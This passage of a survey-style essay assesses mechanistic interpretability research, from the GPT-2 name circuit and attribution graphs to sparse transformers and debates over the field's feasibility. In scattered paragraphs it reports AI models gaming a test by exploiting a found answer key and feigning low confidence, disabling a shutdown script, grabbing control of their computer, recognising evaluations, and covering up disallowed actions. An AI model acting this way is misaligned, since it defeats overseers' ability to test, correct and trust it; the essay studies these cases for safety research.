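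The researchers did not study the MLP blocks. Removing any one of them except the first had little effect on performance, but removing all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task. The researchers also scored the circuit only on the choice between the two names. GPT-2 Small prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives its accuracy as about 80% when the model can choose any token. The circuit explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it sometimes writes something other than either name.

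A good explanation should also predict mistakes. Since the circuit avoids repeated names, repeating "Mary" should lead it to the wrong answer. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit. They also found the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary", which their account did not cover.

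The circuit is now so well known that it is a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because a system that appears to discover it may only be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the circuit's main classes of heads from memory.

### How attribution graphs work

One attention head may do many unrelated jobs on different kinds of text, so heads are awkward units for a general explanation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that begins with a cross-layer transcoder and draws a graph for any single prompt. The graph's nodes are mostly features instead of heads.

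An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP block. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one:

estimated output of block ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W(k→ℓ) × a(k)

Here a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) contains the directions in which those features write to block ℓ. The graphs are shorter because features can write directly to later blocks. On a prompt about capitals, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which one "Copenhagen" feature activated another. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. However, the real model may use the longer route, which the graph would then not show.

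Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model that is easier to read but not very accurate. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model, which had 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or that were easy to predict.

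To study one prompt, they correct the replacement model so that it reproduces the original model exactly on that prompt. They add the difference between each block's real and estimated output as an error node, and they fix the attention patterns and the rescaling at the original's values. All direct effects between features are then linear. An edge's strength is its source feature's activation times a weight. For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a second feature adds 2 to the second feature's input. The total input is the sum of all incoming edges.

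Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. It typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. A researcher then labels the remaining features and combines those that play similar roles.

This graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original model. The researchers reverse the activation of a group of features and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The tests of particular mechanisms are less demanding than they sound, because they usually change several features at once, check only the direction of the effect, and use whichever range of layers produces the largest effect.

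### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's team applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Addition is the clearest case because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see which sums activated each feature.

For "36+59=", the graph contains separate paths for the approximate size of the answer and for its last digit. (Another path has a precision somewhere in between.)

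| Path | Information about the inputs | Lookup feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | Near 30; near 59 | Near 36 plus near 60 | Sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | Sum ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer. Neither path uses the addition method children learn at school.

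The lookup features are necessary because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a feature is active on both of the first two sums, it must also be active on at least one of the other two, neither of which equals 5. (A single neuron can't compute "exclusive or" for the same reason.) A lookup feature only has to detect a particular combination of inputs, and later features can collect the combinations that give the same result.

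The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for a final 6 or 9 weakened everything on the last-digit path but left "the sum is near 92" mostly intact. With the 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the 98.

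Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the same lookup feature active well beyond arithmetic problems, including in citations of the journal *Polymer*. The model can work out that volume 36 came out in 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than more sums in the same format would be.

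When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model answered that it had carried the 1. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to do it.

Two of the other cases show intermediate steps that don't appear in the text. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activates features for Texas, which help produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time.

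In the other case, the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found planning features in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

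### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

The method's biggest gap is attention. It takes attention patterns as given, so it can follow information from one position to another but can't explain why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again. The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it misses the whole induction mechanism, which researchers had already worked out in 2021. On multiple-choice questions, the graph likewise shows that the model picks B because something marks B as correct, but not how B came to be marked.

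Error nodes are another problem because they have no inputs, so any path that reaches one stops there. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a test with a malware request whose spelling and capitals were scrambled, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. This is discouraging for safety work, where the prompts that matter are often unusual.

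The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can matter too. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and recognizing a famous name suppresses them. Explaining why the model made up an answer may require explaining why those features were inactive.

Researchers have since worked on some of these problems. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* includes a July 2025 method for explaining attention patterns through pairs of features and a study of how transcoders can learn the wrong mechanism. Anthropic also released tools for tracing circuits in open-weight models, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations. But the 2026 work on larger models has not produced a complete circuit for anything complicated. The roughly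 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, account for the model's choice between two forms of a verb. Barez and colleagues still listed incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems in 2026.

### Training a model to have simple circuits

A circuit made of transcoder features may partly reflect the transcoder rather than the model it is meant to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided this problem by training models whose own parts are easier to interpret. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons.

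The OpenAI team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts that could achieve a loss of 0.15 with everything else set to its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.86. The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted Python code in general about equally well.

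One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, each as small as a neuron or one channel of an attention head, and 9 edges. One neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, which determines the model's answer. This explanation covers every connection in the circuit, whereas the account of GPT-2 Small treats whole attention heads as single parts.

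Another circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. The same two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of only 0.1, so it should wrongly predict one. The researchers found that long nested lists did cause errors, and so did stray opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had analyzed.

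This is a better test than the extra "Mary", because the mistake is much less obvious and the prediction also held for other models. It doesn't prove that the ordinary models also take an average, since other mechanisms could have trouble with long lists.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser simplifies the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both simpler circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They don't expect the most capable models ever to be trained this way.

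They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps, called bridges, between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried that change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second attempt, on when to write a colon, had a weaker effect. If this worked reliably, a sparse model could serve as a readable guide to an ordinary one, although, as with a transcoder, the two might compute their answers in different ways.

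Single weights may also be interpretable in sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

### Whether circuits recur across models

Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis in 2020, which holds that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even on different tasks. If it is true, researchers can learn what to look for in small models and then recognize it in large ones, instead of starting again with each new model.

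The evidence that different models learn the same circuits is strongest for simple circuits. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every serious image model they examined carefully, and induction heads appear in transformers of many sizes. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in an 18-layer model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and other groups had already found that other language models combine rough size and last digit in similar ways. One group found that language models represent numbers partly by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, which resembles the Clock method in small networks. But some important features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as one for sums that begin with 9, don't fit a description in terms of waves.

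When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model in the family, they again found a small number of heads that directly affected the choice of name. However, some of these heads didn't attend to the names, so the model was apparently doing something more complicated. If a circuit changes this much between two models of the same family, it may not survive in a model a thousand times larger.

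A part found in two models may also do a different job in each. The induction heads in GPT-2 Small normally help predict a repeated token, but in the Mary-and-John sentences they supply a position for other heads to use. Even within one model, the parts of a circuit vary with the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the circuit, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

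So the hypothesis looks more plausible for the general methods models use than for their exact wiring. That would still be useful, since someone who knows about induction heads can look for them in a new model, though they would have to check how the model uses them.

### Whether published circuits are typical

Critics can fairly object that researchers publish the tidy circuits. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". Gao and colleagues analysed three tasks by hand, chosen for their "apparent simplicity", and each circuit took a researcher about a day. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "a biased sample". A reader who knew only the published cases would expect typical model behaviour to be much easier to explain than it is.

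The usual defence of these examples is that they are existence proofs. One example of planning in a poem is enough to show that a model trained to predict the next token can plan ahead. Wang and colleagues compare their work to biologists' study of a few well-chosen species. This is a good defence of the individual findings, but it doesn't support the further claim that most of a model consists of circuits like these, because biologists have independent reasons to think that cells work similarly across species, whereas the universality of circuits is still a hypothesis.

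Not all the evidence comes from selected successes. The 16-fold difference in circuit size is an average over all 20 tasks, including those whose circuits nobody analysed by hand. Lindsey's team also labelled and grouped features before measuring the effects of changing them, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. But people wrote the 20 tasks to be simple and unambiguous, and the estimate of one prompt in four depends on which prompts the researchers tried and what they found satisfying.

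A fairer test would use randomly chosen prompts, set the standard for success in advance and report every failure. If today's methods did badly, better tools might still find simple circuits where current ones find only error nodes. Alternatively, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

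## Why researchers think the work is feasible now

The best-known case for optimism is *The Urgency of Interpretability* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (Amodei, 2025). In it, he argues that people need to understand AI models soon and that they have a real chance of doing so. The second claim needs its own evidence, because the urgency of the work doesn't show that it is feasible.

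How hard the task is also depends on what counts as understanding. A full description would account for everything a network does. A partial account, such as the one for induction heads, explains how a network does one particular thing. A tool can be useful for detecting or changing a behaviour even if nobody knows why it works.

### Urgency and feasibility

Amodei expected AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how they work. Without that knowledge, he argued, developers can't rule out that a model is deceiving them, and they have to find by trial and error the tricks that make it give dangerous help. Some uses also face legal obstacles. Mortgage lenders, for example, must be able to explain their decisions.

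All of this affects how valuable success would be, but it changes the chance of success only indirectly, by drawing people and money into the field.

Amodei cited recent results as evidence that the work is feasible. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and had begun to trace circuits. It had also run an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams managed to identify it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei was willing to bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. Anthropic's own goal was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

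The 30 million features are limited evidence of progress, because Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Anthropic would then have found at most 3% of them, or closer to 1% without the dead features, which made up most of the largest dictionary. The exercise with the planted flaw is better evidence, but it mainly shows that the tools are useful, since a team could find the flaw without explaining how the model worked.

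It isn't clear that Anthropic has reached its goal for 2027. In 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception in truly real-world conditions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Interpretability researchers now help investigate such incidents afterwards, and Lindsey sees a growing need to catch misbehaviour as it happens. The incidents don't prove that interpretability tools would have missed the behaviour, because the tools may not have been running. Amodei also didn't define a test for the goal, such as which problems count or how many a tool may miss.

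The tools sometimes find things that a model's answers would not reveal. *The Story So Far*, Astral Codex Ten's guide to the field for lay readers, describes an example from Anthropic's examination of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos accidentally found the answer key during a test. The output of a second model, trained to put activations into plain English, described a plan to give the right answer with low confidence because high confidence would "look suspicious". Mythos then gave the right answer with low confidence.

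### Access to every part

A researcher who has a network's weights can read every activation, change one, and run the same input again with everything else fixed. Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of a brain's cells at once, and they can't return the brain to exactly its state before an experiment. Amodei suggests that neuroscientists should consider switching fields, partly because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks.

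This premise is true, and nearly all experiments on circuits depend on it, but it guarantees only that researchers can collect data, not that they will interpret it correctly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, lists self-repair among the obstacles to full reverse engineering because it prevents researchers from getting clean information when they intervene. If other components adjust whenever a researcher removes one, an experiment can give the same result every time and still be misleading.

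Experiments are also harder to repeat on models that work as agents, because these models choose tokens partly at random, use tools and act over many turns. A researcher can save the random choices and replay a session, but changing one early activation might change a command the model types and therefore the computer's response. The two runs then have different inputs, so the researcher can learn much less about the effect of the original change by comparing their activations.

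### Structure that recurs and separates

Researchers also assume that networks have parts they can study separately, and that what they learn from one network will help with the next. Curve detectors and induction heads recur across networks, although a larger model may use such parts differently.

It is less clear that the parts are separable. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) tried to explain how training could produce circuits, starting from the Darwinian idea that circuits survive or die out under gradient descent. But the predictions depended heavily on how a circuit is defined, and the obvious definitions didn't seem consistent. The author first treated the question of where one circuit ends and another begins as a detail, but came to see it as the main problem.

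Networks may still have separable parts. Geneticists did useful work for decades before anyone knew what a gene was made of. A rough idea of a circuit is enough to explain how a model closes its quotation marks, but not to make a complete list of the model's circuits, because researchers would have no way of knowing when the list was finished.

### From toy models to large ones

A method can run on a large model without explaining how the model works. Researchers scaled sparse autoencoders from a model with 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet in about seven months, and Nanda's team agrees that scaling up didn't break the method. But the features' apparent meanings were harder to trust than they first seemed. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that seemed to mean "God" but might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

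Circuit analysis has had similar trouble. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), a critique of the field, describes a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved too.

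Nanda's team now demands a better justification for projects on toy models, and even on GPT-2 Small, because it is too easy to spend months on quirks that larger models don't share. Some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers, such as a model detecting that it is being tested, also doesn't exist in small models like a network that adds numbers modulo 113.

Researchers have recently become able to check some findings about large models against a known answer, which used to be possible only with toy models, such as those trained on modular addition. They train a large model to have a particular hidden goal, then ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. The known answer covers only that one behaviour, and a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Nanda's team counts such models among the artificial cases that need extra justification.

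### Open models and shared software

Much of the work now takes few resources. When Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the Jacobian lens, they released their code, ready-made lenses and an online demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. The new version is still a single matrix for each layer, so anyone who uses the old one can swap it in. It also includes an improvement from the R-lens, another variant posted earlier on LessWrong.

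Nanda's team recommends starting with prompts, probes and steering (adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour). It notes that these simple methods suit people outside AI companies because they take less computing power. Attribution graphs require a transcoder, which takes a lot of computing power to train but much less to use afterwards.

However, outsiders can't download the models that people most want to understand. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's team at Anthropic succeeded partly because it was among the first to look inside new frontier models and had private data such as transcripts from training. Outsiders can test on open models whether a method works in general, but only the developer can use it to study the newest closed model. Outsiders can partly get around this by training an open model to behave like the closed one.

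### AI agents as researchers

Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. Even in OpenAI's specially simplified networks, a researcher needed about a day to work out one circuit. At that speed, one person would need about 4,000 working years to work out a million circuits, and ordinary models are harder. Describing a whole model therefore depends on automation.

AI agents already do part of the work. Nanda's team says one of the field's successes is making some investigations systematic enough to hand over to agents. Agents also wrote the neuron descriptions that did well in tests by Tigges and colleagues.

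Those results are good, but they cover only descriptions of single neurons. An agent that correctly identifies a neuron for Colorado hasn't shown that it can work out what 200 neurons compute together. Famous circuits are no use as a test because the agent may have memorized them. Models with planted goals make a fairer test, and Nanda's team suggests using them to test both agents and people. The test should include some models with no planted goal, to catch agents that always report one.

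Researchers also train models to translate activations directly into words, which is how Anthropic found that Mythos had the answer key. In a natural language autoencoder, one step turns activations into text and another reconstructs the activations from that text alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must contain much of the information in the activations, but that information may not be what a human reader would take the text to mean.

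Astral Codex Ten points out that the translating model is also a black box, and that it tends to guess freely when it lacks an answer. If it is a copy of the model under suspicion, its answer about whether the original is plotting something is hard to trust. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given part of the explanation. Such a translator can still be very useful for flagging problems, but it explains little about how the model works.

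### Why describing the parts is not enough

Small gaps in researchers' descriptions of a model's neurons add up quickly. If researchers could describe 99% of the neurons, with the remaining 1% scattered at random, they would have a description of every neuron behind a 20-neuron behaviour about 82% of the time. For a behaviour that depended on 200 neurons, roughly the number behind Llama's choice between "is" and "are", the figure would be 13%. If they could describe only 90% of the neurons, the figure for the 200-neuron behaviour would be practically zero. These figures overstate the problem where a missing neuron hardly matters.

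Even a complete list of a model's parts would not show how they interact. In one test described by Astral Codex Ten, features for security risks and unsafe code were active while Mythos was taking overly aggressive actions to get more control of the computer it ran on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these features to try to curb the behavior, the model became more aggressive. The features' labels were correct, but they didn't show that the model was apparently using the features to recognize risky actions and hold back.

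Percentages can also make a partial account look nearly complete. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a language model's residual stream at one layer with reconstructions from the best autoencoders of the time usually leaves the model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go with a high score. Say a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.3 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and to 12 with the activations set to zero. The usual measure, the share of the loss recovered, is then:

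(12 − 2.3) / (12 − 2.0) = 0.97

If training a model to a loss of 2.0 takes ten times as much computing power as training one to a loss of 2.3, then nine tenths of that computing power went into the missing 3%, and the result is less impressive than it looks. Bushnaq suggests that an autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. In reply, Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but warned that it is hard to convert loss into computing power accurately.

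### The argument from complex systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott think the field rests on a mistaken assumption. They argue that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain their own choices either. A driver may not be able to say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences were involved.

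The comparison with weather is weaker than it looks, because researchers rarely try to explain a model one weight at a time. Features and circuits are already a higher level of description. The driver example shows only that people are bad at reporting their own mechanisms, not that they have none. Claude 3.5 Haiku also misreported how it added 36 and 59, saying that it had carried the 1, but researchers could still find out much of how it did the sum.

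Hendrycks and Hiscott also think it unlikely that anyone could reduce a leading model's behaviour to a paragraph, because its weights fill terabytes. If someone could, they say, the model could probably have been much smaller and more efficient.

This argument is convincing against a one-paragraph explanation, but an explanation can be longer. Engineers don't keep an entire operating system in mind, but look up the part they need. A model that is simple to understand may also take more compute to run. OpenAI's sparse models have simpler circuits than ordinary models of the same ability, but need far more compute.

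Their point about edge cases is harder to answer. A short explanation leaves out exceptions, and Hendrycks and Hiscott observe that the danger often lies in those exceptions. Attribution graphs have this weakness, as the malware request with scrambled spelling showed. A good account of a mechanism can sometimes be used to predict exceptions, as when the account of how a sparse model counts brackets led to a correct prediction of errors on long lists. But researchers would need to predict exceptions in general, including ones that come from parts of the model they have never studied.

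Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude from the field's record that its returns have been "roughly nonexistent", and that funders should assume it will not work out. Their list of disappointments is a little unfair because it includes saliency maps, which Olah wanted to distance the field from, but the feature visualizations and autoencoders do belong on it. "Roughly nonexistent" also understates the scientific value of the work on modular addition and curve detectors, though neither made an AI system safer.

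Hendrycks and his co-author favour a top-down approach called representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to control a model. They note that models often keep much of their behaviour even after researchers remove whole layers, so the organization of the parts may matter more than any part alone. They also argue that Amodei's MRI analogy supports their approach, since an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. Hendrycks helped to develop representation engineering, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Still, some of the most useful results since their article look more like representation engineering than reverse engineering.

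### Google DeepMind's change of aim

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had replaced its goal of complete reverse engineering with "pragmatic interpretability". Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who interviewed Nanda, reported that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

The team's favourite example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests because it often recognized that they were tests. Lindsey's team took two prompts, one saying that the model was in a test and one saying that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference between the resulting activations from the model's activations as it ran, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders had done no better than this single pair of prompts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk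 given just after the announcement, Nanda concluded that the long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem.

Yet the same example shows why people want to know the mechanism. The 8% is a good estimate only if the subtraction stopped the model from recognizing tests and did nothing else that would make it behave worse. Nanda's team calls checking this a core difficulty. In the later experiment on Mythos, suppressing the model's awareness of tests modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, but Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody could tell whether the researchers had removed 1% of that awareness or all of it.

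One of the team's reasons was its disappointment with progress on ambitious projects, including its own. It saw no sign that autoencoders' reconstruction errors would go away, or that networks designed to be interpretable would become efficient enough for frontier models. Looking back, the team felt it had learned little from its first months of work on autoencoders, because it had been improving reconstruction scores without knowing what better scores would be useful for.

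Its other reasons are that models had begun to do things worth investigating and that simple methods were often enough to investigate them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found, without needing to examine activations, that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

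Nanda's team now wants each project to have a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks some larger goal for future ones. Researchers may first follow their curiosity, typically for about two weeks, before looking for such a test. The team calls ambitious work one bet among several and doesn't say it is impossible or should stop, but thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

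### Anthropic's change of aim

Anthropic's interpretability team kept the goal of fully understanding models' mechanisms for longer. Lindsey writes that this had been its main focus, which it pursued by splitting models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year its priorities have shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

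Lindsey first argues that the work is needed. Developers have relied on reading what models write, including their step-by-step reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Someone therefore has to monitor the activations. People also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it caused a serious incident, and the team has put much work into investigating this.

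These reasons would hold even if full description were possible. They also mean that urgency weakens part of Amodei's case. He used it to argue for more interpretability research, but a company in a hurry will prefer a monitor that works next year to an explanation that may take ten years.

The two teams still differ on how to do research. According to Nanda's team, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what "the Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, is. The researchers explored for a month or two before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to it. They finally had something to test, such as whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to trick. A two-week limit might have ended the project before they reached that point.

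### The case for complete understanding

Ambitious interpretability still has defenders, and Barez and colleagues list it alongside pragmatic interpretability as one of six current research orientations. A reader commenting on the Google announcement defends the ambitious kind on historical grounds, arguing that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter's examples are Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had developed them. A rule that research must prove useful within ten years might have excluded both.

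This argument is flawed because it relies only on successful cases. Many people have pursued deep questions for decades without matching Newton's success, and the argument gives no way to predict who will. It does show that a lack of obvious uses is weak evidence against a line of research. The work on induction heads, for example, began with tiny transformers that nobody had a practical reason to explain.

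*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that the new standard will favor work that succeeds on practical tasks, whether or not it produces understanding. Interpretability methods now have to beat methods that treat the model as a black box, despite requiring more effort. It calls on researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

The partial answer from Nanda's team is that a proxy task can itself be about understanding, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting the effect of an intervention. This would protect a theory that already makes predictions, but would do less for one that needs several more years to make any.

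Partial methods, even useful ones, can't rule out a hidden goal in a network, so there is still a safety reason to seek a full description, although that doesn't make one any easier to achieve.

### How far each premise reaches

Fully describing a neural network would require every premise to hold in its strong form. Only the premise that researchers have access to the network comes close. The other premises support more modest aims.

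| Premise | Furthest aim it supports | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read and change every part | Full description, if the other premises hold | Provides data but no explanation |
| Networks have recurring, separable parts | Partial mechanism | No agreed way to say where one circuit ends |
| Methods carry over from toy models to large ones | Partial mechanism, mostly for simple tasks | Methods run at scale but leave much unexplained |
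| Open models and shared software make the work cheap | Partial mechanism in open models | Outsiders can't inspect the leading closed models |
| AI agents can do much of the labour | Useful tool | Good descriptions of single neurons don't show that agents can find mechanisms |

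## What the rise from three papers to twenty-three measures

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka see the growing number of papers as another promising sign. In spring 2025 they searched Web of Science, a database of journal articles and conference papers, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. They also searched for "explainable artificial intelligence", the name of the wider effort to explain what AI systems do.

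| Search phrase | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Growth, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 | 7.7-fold |
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 | 2.1-fold |
| First as a percentage of second | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% | |

Mechanistic interpretability went from about one paper for every 311 on explainable AI to one for every 85. Explainable AI still gained far more papers, 1,029 compared with 20. These ratios aren't strict shares, because a paper about attention heads may never mention explainable AI.

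Publication counts for new terms often rise steeply from almost nothing. "Explainable artificial intelligence" went from 2 publications in 2017 to 22 in 2018, so mechanistic interpretability's first jump is not unusual, and either rapid growth or very little growth could follow it.

### Faults in the search

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka name two problems with their search method, exclusion and broadness. Exclusion is missing relevant work, which happens because some researchers study networks' mechanisms without knowing the term "mechanistic interpretability", and because the database doesn't cover the blogs and forums where much of the early research appeared. Broadness is finding irrelevant work, since biologists, physicists and engineers also talk about mechanistic explanations. Broadness was worst in PubMed, a medical database, where one result combined machine learning with mechanistic models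 of a brain cancer. They judged the Web of Science results accurate but sparse, so exclusion is the bigger problem there.

A small change in a search phrase can greatly change the number of publications found. For 2024, Web of Science returned 64 publications for "interpretable artificial intelligence" and 960 for "interpretable machine learning". That is 15 times as many, and few readers would expect the fields the two phrases describe to differ that much in size.

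The search may also have been too broad. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", they found isolated papers going back to 2010, about ten years before Olah gave the phrase its present meaning. With only three papers from 2022, even one mistake changes the growth figure substantially. The count gives 7.7-fold growth, but the figure would be 11.5-fold if one of the three was about something else, or 4.6-fold if the search missed two relevant papers from that year.

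The figures are also inconsistent. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give 23 as the 2024 result both for "mechanistic interpretability" alone and for the phrase combined with "machine learning". Both can be right only if every paper the first search found also matched the second. Elsewhere they say that the phrase alone returned 24 papers in all on 17 April 2025, yet the counts for 2022 to 2024 add up to 35. The yearly counts may be from 8 May, the date of their explainable AI figures, but 11 older papers seems like a lot for the database to have added in three weeks. Perhaps the 24 came from a narrower search or covered only one year. The searches still found a few dozen papers at most, but these discrepancies are a good reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

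Databases often add papers months after publication, so a search in spring 2025 may have missed some from late 2024, which would make the rise look smaller than it was.

### How little such small numbers fix

Even if the search worked perfectly, luck would affect the count. A slow reviewer can push a paper into the next year, and the search can miss a paper whose abstract omits the two-word search term.

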